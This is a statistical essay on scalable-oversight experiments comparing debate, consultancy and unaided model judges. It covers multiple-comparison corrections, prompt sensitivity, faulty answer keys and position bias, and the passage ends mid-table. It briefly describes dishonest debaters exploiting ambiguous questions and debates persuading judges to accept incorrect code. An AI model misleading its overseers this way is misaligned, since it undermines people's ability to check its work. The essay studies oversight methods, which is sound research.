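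Debate's consistent advantage over consultancy depends on which form of consultancy it is compared with. Kenton and colleagues also estimated the results of open consultancy by keeping only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen. The model's choice was correct on 88% of extractive, 84% of closed and 71% of multimodal questions. Open consultancy was more accurate than debate on the extractive tasks. On the other tasks, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. But when the model chose the wrong answer, judges noticed the error far more often in a debate. These results reuse existing sessions, so they add comparisons but no independent data.

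The researchers also found no significant difference from cutting three rounds to one, writing one version of each argument instead of four, showing the judge six worked examples, or letting debaters take turns. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not change these findings, because it can only make a non-significant result less significant. Some of these changes may still have had effects too small to detect. Asking judges to reason before answering sometimes lowered accuracy, but the researchers found this pattern by looking across many combinations of judge, protocol and task type.

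### Debate against the unaided judge

The comparison between debate and the unaided judge matters most to a developer deciding whether debate is worth the effort. It accounts for nine of the 39 tests, with four judges on each of the first two task types and one on the third. On the closed tasks, the only significant result in favour of debate is with GPT-3.5 as the judge (p = 0.037).

That result fails Holm's rule whatever the other six p-values are. At least three of the nine p-values are 0.037 or larger (0.037, 0.1 and 0.11), so the threshold for 0.037 is at most 0.05/3, or 0.017. The corrected p-value is at least 3 × 0.037, or 0.11.

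Under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, whether 0.037 passes depends on its exact rank. If the other six p-values are all smaller, it ranks seventh and passes, because its threshold is 0.05 × 7/9 = 0.0389. If one of the six is clearly larger, 0.037 ranks sixth at best and fails, because its threshold drops to 0.0333.

The evidence that debate helps GPT-3.5 on mathematics and logic probably depends on the test for a different judge, Gemma, on the extractive reading tasks. The study describes Gemma's result in two slightly different ways. In one sentence, Gemma does "no better" with debate than alone. In another, it does better alone on the closed tasks, "as in the extractive case". If the first sentence means that the difference was not significant, GPT-3.5's result fails the correction for multiple comparisons. If the second means that Gemma was significantly worse with debate, GPT-3.5's result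 can pass.

Even a passing result would be fragile, because random shuffling makes the p-value itself an estimate. With 10,000 rounds, a p-value of 0.037 has a standard error of about 0.0019, so it is only one standard error below the threshold of 0.0389. Rerunning the same test on the same verdicts with different random numbers could change the outcome.

The table shows how the verdict on this one p-value changes with the family.

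| Family | Tests | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| This test alone | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| GPT-3.5, debate against unaided | 2 | Passes if the extractive result is at most 0.025 | Passes |
| All judges on closed tasks, debate against unaided | 4 | Fails | Passes if Gemma's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's results are both at most 0.0375 |
| All debate against unaided | 9 | Fails | Passes if the other six are all at most 0.0389 |
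| All pairs of protocols | 39 | Fails | Passes only if at least 29 of the 39 tests are significant under the rule |

The family of nine is more natural because the study's question was whether debate helps weaker judges on different kinds of task. Someone who had decided in advance to study GPT-3.5 alone could still defend the family of two. Kenton and colleagues cautiously conclude that the two middle judges show either a small benefit from debate or none. Their data support that conclusion, but not the claim that debate improves weak judges on closed tasks.

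### When the judge is as strong as the debaters

Debate also did worse in some of the same tests. On the closed tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro was significantly less accurate when it judged a debate between two copies of itself than when it answered alone.

In the family of nine comparisons, Holm's rule would count this loss as significant if its p-value is at most 0.05/9 = 0.0056, and would not if the p-value is above 0.0125. Between those values, the outcome depends on the other comparisons. The five closed tasks have 640 questions in total. If exactly one of the two protocols is right on 21% of them, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so a loss of 5 points or more would be significant and a loss of less than about 4.5 points would not be. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate judge, the two protocols probably disagreed less often than that, and a slightly smaller loss might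 be significant.

An earlier study also supports the finding. In it, Khan and colleagues compared the two protocols on questions without a hidden text, using the same model as judge and debater. Kenton and colleagues describe their finding as similar to some of those results. An earlier finding from different models protects against a fluke better than any correction within one study.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, debate beat the unaided judge on extractive tasks and lost to it on closed tasks. Both differences were significant at the 5% level, so each is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the reversal passes the Gail–Simon sign test with a p-value of at most 0.025. The other judges did not show this reversal. Debate helped GPT-3.5 on both task types and did not help Gemma on either. It helped Gemini 1.0 Pro on extractive tasks but made no clear difference on closed ones.

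A reversal between task types could have appeared in any of six comparisons. There was one for each judge between extractive and closed tasks, and two more involved the multimodal task. With a Bonferroni correction for six sign tests, both differences must be at least 2.4 standard errors from zero. On the closed tasks, the loss would have to be at least about 4.3 points under the same assumptions.

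Even if the reversal is real, it has limited relevance to oversight. Kenton and colleagues point out that the debaters have no superior ability for an equally strong judge to learn from, so in this case the closed tasks provide little evidence about supervising a stronger model. On the extractive tasks, the same judge could learn from the debaters because only they could read the text.

The two versions of GPQA offer a more controlled comparison. In both, an unaided judge sees a question and two possible answers, so if the questions are the same, any change in debate's lead must come from the debates. The comparison is then also more precise, because the unaided accuracy cancels out and only two accuracies remain. But the debaters in the extractive version read an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which is more direct help than a story or an encyclopedia article. A reversal between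 these versions would show that debate works better when the debaters can read the solution.

The judges also differ from one another on the closed tasks, where GPT-3.5 did better with debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The sign test for this pair gives a p-value of at least 0.0185, which is half of 0.037 because the test is one-sided. Four judges form six pairs, and correcting for six comparisons raises the p-value to at least 0.11.

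The Gail–Simon test gives stronger evidence of a reversal when it uses all four judges together. The p-value is about 0.02 if Gemini 1.0 Pro's difference favoured debate and about 0.08 if it did not. Both figures assume that the losses for Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro were significant and that the judges are independent, although they answered the same questions. The reversal between judges is therefore plausible but unproven.

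### Two statements about consultancy on images

The study's main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than the other protocols on the multimodal task, but an appendix reports low p-values for debate against consultancy "though not for the multimodal case". The version that Kenton and colleagues published at NeurIPS keeps both statements.

The main text and the appendix are compatible if the p-value for this task is below 0.05 but well above those for the other task types. The main text calls any p-value below 0.05 significant, while the appendix may reserve "low" for much smaller values. Alternatively, consultancy may have been significantly worse than the unaided judge but not significantly worse than debate, in which case the main text's claim is too broad. Either way, the evidence that debate beat consultancy on this task is weak at best.

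Even after correction, the result again depends on which tests are in the family. Among the nine tests of debate against consultancy, if the other eight have very small p-values, Holm's rule passes them first and compares the multimodal p-value with the full 0.05, so any value below 0.05 passes. The family of 39 also includes p-values of 0.037, 0.1 and 0.11. A multimodal p-value of 0.03, for example, would be tested before those three, so its threshold would be at most 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and it would fail.

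Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy seems well supported on the extractive and closed tasks, where it appears with all four judges. The multimodal task had one judge and 128 questions, and gave no clear result.

### Five tasks are not all closed tasks

Kenton and colleagues computed their error bars by pooling the questions of each task type and treating them as independent draws from one population. The permutation test also uses single questions as its units. For the closed tasks, both methods therefore address what would happen with new questions from the same five sources in the same proportions. That is reasonable, but a developer with a sixth kind of closed task needs to know how much debate's advantage varies from one task to another.

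Suppose debate leads the unaided judge by 11, 8 and 4 points on three closed tasks and trails by 1 and 2 points on the other two, for an average lead of 4 points. With 128 questions per task and the 21% discordant share used above, the pooled standard error is 1.8 points and the 95% interval runs from about +0.4 to +7.6, so debate seems to help. But leaving out the task with the 11-point lead reduces the average to 2.25 points, and the interval then includes zero.

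If we treat the five tasks as a sample from a larger population of closed tasks, the standard error of the average lead is 5.6/√5 = 2.5 points, where 5.6 is the standard deviation of the five leads. The 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, because five values give only an uncertain estimate of the standard deviation. It runs from −3 to +11 points.

The bootstrap gives a similar result if it redraws whole tasks instead of single questions. In this example, the middle 95% of redraws runs from −0.4 to +8.4. The interval includes zero but is still too narrow, because a bootstrap with only five tasks underestimates the variation between them. The bootstrap fails with the single multimodal task, because every redraw is identical and the interval has no width.

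Adding more questions per task cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few tasks. If debate's true lead had a standard deviation of 4 points across tasks, the average lead over five tasks would have a standard error of 1.8 points even with unlimited questions on each.

Results probably vary among the closed tasks for reasons other than chance. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the logic task, the error came from the judge's faulty reasoning, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. In 6 of the 12 from TruthfulQA, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question. A judge better at logic would reduce the first kind of error but might not reduce the second.

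Counting wins and losses on the five closed tasks is not enough to establish, at the 5% level, that debate does better or worse on closed tasks in general. If debate were equally likely to win or lose on any new task, it would win all five or lose all five 6% of the time. With three extractive tasks, it would win all three or lose all three 25% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues report that debate was ahead of assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. If each protocol were equally likely to come out ahead on each task, one of them would lead on all nine only 0.4% of the time, or 0.8% if the two versions of GPQA count as one task. The researchers chose their tasks for variety rather than at random, so these figures are only a guide, but they support a general advantage over assigned consultancy. No result against the unaided judge gives similar support for a general advantage.

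### The case against correcting

Some researchers prefer not to correct for multiple comparisons at all, and they have good arguments. The evidence about GPT-3.5 consists of its own verdicts, and testing Gemini 1.0 Pro in the same study does not change them. If the team had published a separate paper on each judge, nobody would have asked for a correction across the four papers. Penalising researchers for testing more judges in one study also discourages the broad experiments this field needs.

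Correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose debate truly leads by 5 points on 640 questions, with the usual 21% discordant share. An uncorrected test would detect this lead about 79% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, the figure falls to 50% for nine tests, 33% for 39 and 22% for 135. If the real effect is a loss of accuracy, missing it may harm a developer more than a false alarm would.

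A third argument is that in exploratory work, which looks for ideas worth testing later, a false positive wastes one follow-up experiment, whereas a missed effect may never be studied again. False-positive rates also apply only when two protocols have exactly the same accuracy, which is doubtful for any pair.

These arguments are convincing for deciding what to test next, but weaker for deciding what to believe, because studies usually highlight their significant results, and selecting results for significance exaggerates the differences. If debate's true lead over the unaided judge is 2 points and the standard error is 1.8, the observed lead has to reach about 3.6 points to be significant. Every significant result in debate's favour would then overstate the true lead by at least 75%. The fact that protocols are never exactly equal does not help either, because when the true difference is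 tiny, a significant result can easily point in the wrong direction, which is the mistake that produces a false reversal.

Researchers can avoid much of the loss of power by naming one or two main comparisons before they see the data and correcting only for those. They can report the rest as exploratory, with all the p-values, so that readers can correct for the set of comparisons relevant to their own question. Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable for these exploratory comparisons, since a developer choosing which protocols to try can tolerate a few false leads.

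A promising exploratory result needs to be tested again on new questions. A team could check GPT-3.5's gain by repeating that one comparison on 640 new questions from the same five tasks. A single planned test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If debate and the unaided judge were equally accurate, a given comparison would be significant in the same direction in both the original test and the repeat only about once in 800 attempts.

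## Prompt wording, judge choice and faulty answer keys

Repeating a comparison on new questions guards against a lucky sample but not against a badly worded prompt or a faulty answer key, because the repeat normally reuses both. Two studies by one small team show how much these details can matter. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. In May, working with Naman Goyal, they reported that debate beat consultancy with three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference with the other two.

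### What changed between February and May

In both studies, a stronger model solves a problem and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Both use open consultancy, with each model defending its own solution, and two rounds of speeches. The studies differ in most other ways.

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5-mini judged by GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-8B judged by Qwen3-4B | Five newer pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5 |
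| Tasks | BigCodeBench+ (Python functions) and ARC-AGI (puzzles about coloured grids) | CodeContests+ (competitive programming) and ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) |
| Format | One or two proposed solutions, one or four drafts of each speech | One solution and one critic |
| Measure | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| Answer key for code | BigCodeBench's tests, many of them faulty | A new set of machine-written tests |

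The judge's prompts changed too, since the tasks were different and the judge no longer had two solutions to mark.

The studies match most closely on the grid puzzles. In the February study, when GPT-5-nano judged a single solution and each speech had one draft, accuracy was 72.6% under debate and 78.0% under consultancy. In the May study, debate led by about 11 points of accuracy with both pairs of models that worked on ARC-AGI-2. Both comparisons use a proposer and a critic, with an exact grid as the answer key, so the format, the measure and faulty coding tests cannot explain the reversal. It could come from the models, the puzzles or the prompts, but the two studies cannot separate their effects.

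A better-controlled reversal appears within the February study. When the debaters wrote four drafts of each speech and used the highest-scoring one, debate's 5.4-point deficit on those puzzles became a 5.1-point lead (80.1% against 75.0%). The solutions stayed the same, so only the speeches changed. The lead has a p-value below 0.01, so its standard error is below 2 points. If the deficit is about equally precise, the Gail–Simon sign test gives a p-value below 0.005. The p-value stays below 0.04 after a Bonferroni correction for the study's eight such pairs of conditions.

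The extra drafts shifted the comparison significantly towards debate in two of the eight pairs, both on ARC-AGI, and towards consultancy in two others, both on BigCodeBench+. All four shifts remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

### The May results

Elasky and colleagues measured debate's lead in macro-F1. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. Then

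F1 for acceptances = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for rejections = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The table gives it in points out of 100. The intervals come from a bootstrap over the problems.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead in macro-F1 | p | Debate's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | +15.7 (+6.2 to +25.8) | 0.003 | +10.9 (+4.2 to +17.6) |
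| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | +14.0 (+6.1 to +22.7) | <0.001 | +10.8 (+5.0 to +17.5) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 coding problems | +14.0 (+10.5 to +17.8) | <0.001 | +7.6 (+5.2 to +9.7) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Same problems | +1.4 (−0.9 to +3.7) | 0.23 | +1.3 (−0.4 to +3.1) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Same problems | −0.2 (−3.4 to +3.1) | 0.93 | +0.6 (−2.2 to +3.4) |

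The accuracy figures come from a discussion under the team's blog post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, and a judge that favours one verdict scores lower on macro-F1 even if its verdicts are random. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts solutions at random has a macro-F1 of 50 when it accepts half of them and about 40 when it accepts 90%, although its accuracy is 50% in both cases.

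The concern is valid, but the effect is small here. The researchers calculated that random judges accepting solutions as often as the Qwen3.5-35B judge did (79% of the time under debate and 86% under consultancy) would give debate a lead of about one point, compared with the 14 observed. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones, is 50% for any random judge, and debate leads on it by 13 to 14 points with the same three pairs. Switching from accuracy to macro-F1 made debate's advantage look larger but did not create it.

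### Five tests or thirty

All three gains remain significant after Holm's correction for the five main comparisons. The Opus result has the third-smallest p-value, 0.003, which is below its threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.0167.

Elasky and colleagues treat their roughly 30 comparisons as separate exploratory families and leave any correction across families to the reader. Their tables and text contain 31 different p-values for these comparisons, of which 15 are smaller than 0.003. In a single family of 31, the Opus result has a threshold of 0.05/16, or 0.0031. Its published p-value of 0.003 barely passes, and it may not pass before rounding, when it could be as high as 0.0035. The bootstrap adds more uncertainty, because a p-value of 0.003 from 10,000 redraws has a standard error of about 0.0008.

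The researchers also compared prompts in six cases without publishing p-values. All six had small effects, and including them would lower the threshold to 0.0023, which the Opus result would fail to meet. The Opus result would also fail a Bonferroni correction for 31 tests, but it would easily pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule.

The Opus gain in accuracy is still reasonably credible, because it has a p-value of 0.001 and the Gemini models made a similar gain on the same puzzles. Its size is much less certain, since the interval runs from 6 to 26 points.

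For the two pairs without a clear gain, Elasky and colleagues calculated the smallest true gain their study would detect 80% of the time. This was 3.3 points for gpt-oss and 4.6 for the weaker Qwen pair. They therefore describe these results as ruling out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points, and do not claim that debate has no effect. Small losses are also possible, since the intervals extend down to −0.9 and −3.4.

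The lead is 14.2 points larger for the stronger Qwen pair than for the weaker one, with a standard error of about 2.5 if the two leads are independent. This interaction is more than five standard errors from zero, but it is not a reversal, because the weaker pair's lead is practically zero.

The researchers' explanation for this variation is less secure. They found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. The critic had this advantage in all three pairs that gained from debate, and had little or none in the other two. But a measure unrelated to debate's benefit would still rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten. The researchers had also considered the judge's general ability and the gap between a model's skill at checking and at solving, and neither fitted.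 With three unrelated measures to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is about 27%. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs.

A June update of the post added three pairs on mathematics problems. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy on these problems by 5.0 points of accuracy (interval 1.8 to 8.1), so the lack of a gain on code was not a fixed property of those models. But debate won because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 in macro-F1 when it saw only the solution, 74.6 after a debate and 68.2 after a consultancy.

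### A simpler prompt and a larger judge

Elasky and colleagues tested how much the stronger Qwen pair's 14-point lead depended on the judge and its instructions. They kept the solutions and speeches and reran only the final verdict, using two versions of the prompt and two sizes of judge. The larger judge was the same model as the debaters. The scores are macro-F1.

| Judge | Prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
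|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 (0.045 to 0.103) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 (0.008 to 0.058) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 (−0.005 to 0.044) |

The simpler prompt cut the original lead by 6.7 points, about half, and the larger judge cut it by 10.7 points, about three quarters. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance. If the leads were independent, the drops would be 2.8 and 4.7 standard errors from zero, respectively. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because the judges read the same transcripts.

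With both the larger judge and the simpler prompt, debate's lead is no longer significant (p = 0.12). However, it is only 1.4 points smaller (standard error about 1.8) than the significant lead with the larger judge and the original prompt, so this comparison does not establish that the simpler prompt changed the lead with the larger judge. Debate's lead shrinks but does not reverse, as it is ahead in all four rows.

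Consultancy scores range from 0.692 to 0.820 across the four rows, while debate scores stay between 0.833 and 0.847. In a debate, the judge can rely on the critic's verdicts, which were the same in all four rows. For the pairs that benefited from debate, the judge's score stayed within 3 points of the critic's. In a consultancy, nobody else checks the solution, so the score depends on how well the judge can check it.

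The original prompt seems to have made that harder for the smaller judge. It contained four extra instructions: work through an example independently, treat the proposer's defence as biased, mark a solution wrong only after finding an input on which it fails, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. In the first version of the post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal wrote that this prompt had made the judge reject many more correct solutions but not many more wrong ones. In one such case from the transcripts they read, the judge claimed that a program would overwrite the last item of a list, although the line above prevented that.

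The simpler prompt must also have led the smaller judge to accept fewer wrong solutions. With the original prompt, the judge wrongly rejected only 3.5% of all solutions under consultancy and wrongly accepted 16.0%. Removing every wrongful rejection would raise its score from 0.69 to about 0.73, still below the 0.774 it reached with the simpler prompt.

The last two extra instructions may explain why the prompt mattered only for the smaller judge without a critic, because both favour acceptance. Under them, a small judge that suspects an error but can't find a failing input has to accept the solution. In a debate, the critic can supply the input, and a larger judge can more often find one on its own. The researchers removed all four instructions at once, so testing this explanation would require removing them one at a time.

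Elasky and colleagues treat the 7.3-point lead as their prompt-robust estimate for this pair. It has a clear advantage over the 14-point figure because it compares each protocol at its better setting, since both scored higher under the simpler prompt with the smaller judge. But the estimate is based on only two prompts, and a third could change it again.

### A change of sign on gpt-oss

When the researchers repeated the prompt experiment with gpt-oss, debate's lead went from +1.4 points under one wording to −1.6 under the other. Neither lead is significant (p = 0.23 and 0.27). The difference between them (the interaction) is 3.0 points, with an interval from about −0.7 to +6.7 if the two leads are independent, and the sign test gives p = 0.14. These results could easily occur if debate had no true lead under either wording.

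The simpler prompt also made the judge less likely to give its verdict in the fixed format that a program needs to read it. The program could read more than 99% of verdicts with the original prompt but only 87% of verdicts on debates with the simpler one, apparently because the longer instructions had also helped the judge keep to the format. About 125 verdicts were unreadable, enough to move debate's score by several points. Researchers can avoid this by restricting the judge's output to valid verdicts or by asking again when a verdict is unreadable. They should also report the rate of unreadable verdicts for each protocol.

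The effect of the prompt reversed much more clearly than the ranking of the protocols did. When the judge saw only the solution, the simpler prompt raised macro-F1 by 8.5 points with Qwen3.5-35B and lowered it by 6.9 with gpt-oss-20B. Both changes have p-values below 0.001, though unreadable verdicts may account for part of the drop with gpt-oss-20B. If a study compares judges using a single prompt, a difference in how well the prompt suits them may therefore look like a difference in ability.

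### How a faulty answer key can reverse a ranking

BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python tasks, with an average of 5.6 automatic tests per task. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests. One task is to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test requires nine. In one debate on this task, both models wrote code that returned ten, and the judge accepted it. The code failed the tests, so the experiment recorded the judge's sensible verdict as an error.

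Errors like this don't necessarily favour either protocol. Suppose the answer key is wrong on a share *e* of the questions. Let *d*₁ be debate's true lead in accuracy on questions with a correct key and *d*₂ its true lead on questions with a faulty one. On the faulty questions every right verdict counts as wrong, so

measured lead = (1 − *e*) × *d*₁ − *e* × *d*₂.

If a fraction *e* of the answer key is wrong, and debate's true lead is the same on correctly and incorrectly keyed questions, the measured lead is 1 − 2*e* times the true lead. With 10% of the key wrong, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 8 points and keeps its sign.

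The sign of debate's measured lead can change if debate has a larger effect on the questions with a faulty key. Suppose the key is wrong on 20% of questions. Debate's true lead is 4 points where the key is right and 30 points where it is wrong, because the wrongly keyed tasks are ambiguous and a discussion between two models helps the judge see that the code is fine. Debate's true lead is then 9.2 points overall, but the measured lead is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 30 = −2.8 points, because the faulty key marks the judge's correct answers as wrong.

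Adding more questions would make this problem worse. If exactly one of the two protocols is right on 21% of the questions, as in earlier examples, the interval around −2.8 extends about 8 points either way with 128 questions, but only 0.8 points with 12,800 questions from the same source. With the larger set, the better protocol would show a highly significant loss.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a critic notices that good code will fail a mistaken test and persuades the judge to reject the code, the verdict counts as correct under the faulty key. Elasky and colleagues argue that faulty tests hurt debate more than consultancy, because only debate rewards a participant for pointing out the mismatch between a task and its tests.

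When the models are good at the task, errors in the key also concentrate among the solutions marked as wrong. If 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct and the tests mistakenly fail 5% of those, the key marks 145 solutions as wrong, and 45 of them (31%) are actually right. A study that focuses on the judge's verdicts on wrong solutions, or uses macro-F1 to give them more weight, is especially vulnerable to these errors.

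### Can faulty tests explain the February result?

The largest loss for debate in February was on BigCodeBench+, with GPT-5-mini writing two solutions per task. The judge accepted 30% of the failed solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako first concluded that judges are too easily persuaded when both solutions are wrong. In May, the team instead attributed the increase to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests.

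The February post and the May paper disagree about which tests the February experiments used. The post says they used a cleaned version of BigCodeBench, made after the team found broken tests in 171 tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208. The May paper reports the same 90% and 30% for the original BigCodeBench. Even the cleaned version may still contain many errors, since a later review of the 1,140 original tasks, done mostly by language models, found possible problems in 646, including 552 with ambiguous descriptions.

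Faulty tests are unlikely to explain the whole increase in either case. Suppose debate did not change how often the judge accepted incorrect code, and that after consultancy the judge accepted correct code at least as often as incorrect code. The judge would then have accepted at most 39% of the incorrect code under both protocols, and rejected at least 61%. But after debates it rejected only 10% of all the solutions that failed the tests. At most 10/61, or 16%, of those solutions could therefore be incorrect, and at least 84% would have to be correct. That seems too high, so debate probably also persuaded the judge to accept some incorrect code.

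The coding tests also don't affect results on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. Only 8 of the 16 conditions used the coding benchmark, BigCodeBench+, so at least 3 of debate's 11 losses were on ARC-AGI.

The February post reports that cleaning the benchmark raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points, several times the typical difference between two protocols. But the cleaning method may introduce a smaller bias. The reviewers looked for faults by reading debates, so they are more likely to have found faults that debates expose than faults that show up only in a consultancy. This could favour debate in later comparisons on the cleaned tasks. The May study used other problems, so this bias does not affect it.

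Another check takes less work and applies to any comparison of accuracy. When two protocols reach the same verdict on a question, correcting the answer key changes both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Researchers therefore need to recheck only the questions on which the verdicts differ, ideally without knowing which protocol produced which verdict. If the verdicts differ on 21% of 128 questions, that is about 27 questions.

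### How sensitive are model judges to wording?

The two prompts in the Qwen experiment gave the judge different instructions, so some change was to be expected. Prompts with the same meaning can also produce different verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judge models on 880 items. One pair of prompts asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", with the same yes-or-no answer. Each judge saw every item twice under each wording, which allows a simple correction for ordinary noise:

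cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between the two wordings.

For example, if a judge repeats its verdict 97% of the time with the same prompt and 91% of the time with a reworded one, rewording lowers the repeat rate by 6 points. A researcher who never reran the original prompt would attribute all of the changed verdicts, 9% of the total, to the wording.

Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks in the study, and on two of them the effect exceeded the researchers' threshold for practical importance. The effect was about three times as large for rating a summary from 1 to 5 as for the next most sensitive task. This is mildly reassuring for oversight experiments, which mostly ask for a choice between two verdicts. Within one family of models, parameter count did not predict which judges were more stable.

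Averaging over repeated trials removes only the random part of the variation in a judge's verdicts, so the effect of prompt wording can remain. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on 10 questions under two equivalent prompts, with 20 trials each. For several questions, the majority verdict depended on the prompt. Ten questions are too few to estimate how common this is.

Hua and colleagues, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring, such as marking a right answer wrong because of its format. The unreadable gpt-oss verdicts fit that explanation, but the 8-point change in Qwen's consultancy score probably does not, since no such failures were reported there.

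Rewording a prompt can also change many verdicts without changing the ranking. If a judge becomes wrong on some questions it had right, and right on equally many it had wrong, its accuracy stays the same. Like a change of judge, a change of prompt can reverse a ranking only if it affects one protocol more than another, so a study has to run every protocol under every prompt to detect that difference.

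### Reporting results over many prompts

Social scientists developed multiverse analysis for results that depend on many defensible choices. They repeat the analysis under every reasonable combination of those choices. A specification curve shows the resulting estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked below it. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalyses one study under 960 combinations, including different classification models and statistical tests. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) brings the approach closer to oversight by varying the model judge in Arena-Hard, a test for chatbots.

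For a comparison of debate and consultancy, the method could work as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, list the reasonable choices, for instance five judge prompts, three judge models and two ways of handling unreadable verdicts. This gives 30 combinations.
2. Check that the prompts ask for the same judgement and allow the same answers.
3. Generate the solutions and speeches once, then rerun only the verdicts for every combination. Repeat one combination unchanged to measure ordinary noise.
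4. Calculate debate's lead and its interval for each combination, and plot the leads from smallest to largest.
5. Report the median, the range and the number of leads with each sign, along with the average effect of each choice.
6. For the uncertainty of the median, redraw the questions with a bootstrap and recalculate all 30 leads each time.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one prompt swapped the meanings of the two answers, which made every judge look inconsistent.

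Fixing the list in advance matters because the choices can be used to reach almost any conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing viewpoints analysed the same survey data on immigration and welfare. Together they produced 4,392 analyses without major errors, and each side tended to explore and select those that suited its view.

The published scores for the stronger Qwen pair allow a very small version of this. Comparing debate with consultancy, or with a judge who sees only the solution, under two prompts and two judges gives eight estimates of debate's lead. From smallest to largest, they are 1.9, 3.3, 3.6, 5.1, 7.3, 10.1, 14.0 and 17.2 points. All are positive, but the median is 6.2, less than half of the headline figure. For gpt-oss, the same comparisons with one judge give leads of −1.6, −0.5, +0.9 and +1.4 points, which are consistent with noise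 around zero.

All eight leads come from the same problems and the same debates, so the share of positive leads cannot serve as a p-value.

If the tested prompts are typical of those that other researchers might write, the uncertainty of the average lead has two parts:

standard error = √(*s*² / *P* + SE²).

Here *P* is the number of prompts, *s* is the standard deviation of debate's true lead across prompts, and SE is the usual standard error due to the questions. For the 14-point lead, SE is 1.9 points. If *s* were 4 points, the full standard error with one prompt would be 4.4 points, and an unlimited number of questions would lower it only to 4. Ten prompts with the original questions would lower it to 2.3.

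An average over prompts helps predict what another team will find, since that team will write its own prompt. A developer who can choose the prompt needs to compare the protocols using the best prompt for each. To do this fairly, the developer would try the same number of candidate prompts for each protocol, pick the best ones on one set of questions, and compare the protocols with those prompts on another set. Otherwise one protocol may win only because more work went into its prompts.

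## The order of answers and speakers

Every judge's prompt has to list one answer before the other. The order has nothing to do with which answer is right, but a judge may still favour an answer because it comes first or second. Researchers call this position bias.

### How order distorts accuracy

Suppose a judge knows the right answer with probability *d* (which here does not mean debate's lead, as it did earlier). Otherwise the judge guesses, and picks the first option with probability *q*. Then

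accuracy with the correct answer first = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

accuracy with the correct answer second = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*).

If the correct answer comes first half the time, accuracy is the average of the two, *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, and *q* drops out. If the correct answer always comes first, the experiment overstates accuracy by

inflation = (1 − *d*)(*q* − ½).

With *d* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7, the judge scores 85% when the correct answer is first, 65% when it is second and 75% in a balanced set. Always putting the correct answer first therefore inflates accuracy by 10 points. If the judge favours the second option, *q* is below ½ and the same ordering understates accuracy.

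The factor 1 − *d* means that position matters most when the judge is unsure. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes position bias in model judges as strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Experiments that pair the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one should therefore be more exposed to position bias than those that draw the wrong answer at random.

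Position bias, like a change of judge or prompt, can create a false ranking only if it affects one protocol more than another. In this invented example, the judge is more accurate alone than in debates apart from this bias, but it favours the first option only in debates.

| Protocol | *d* | *q* | Correct answer always first | Correct answer always second | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question answering | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
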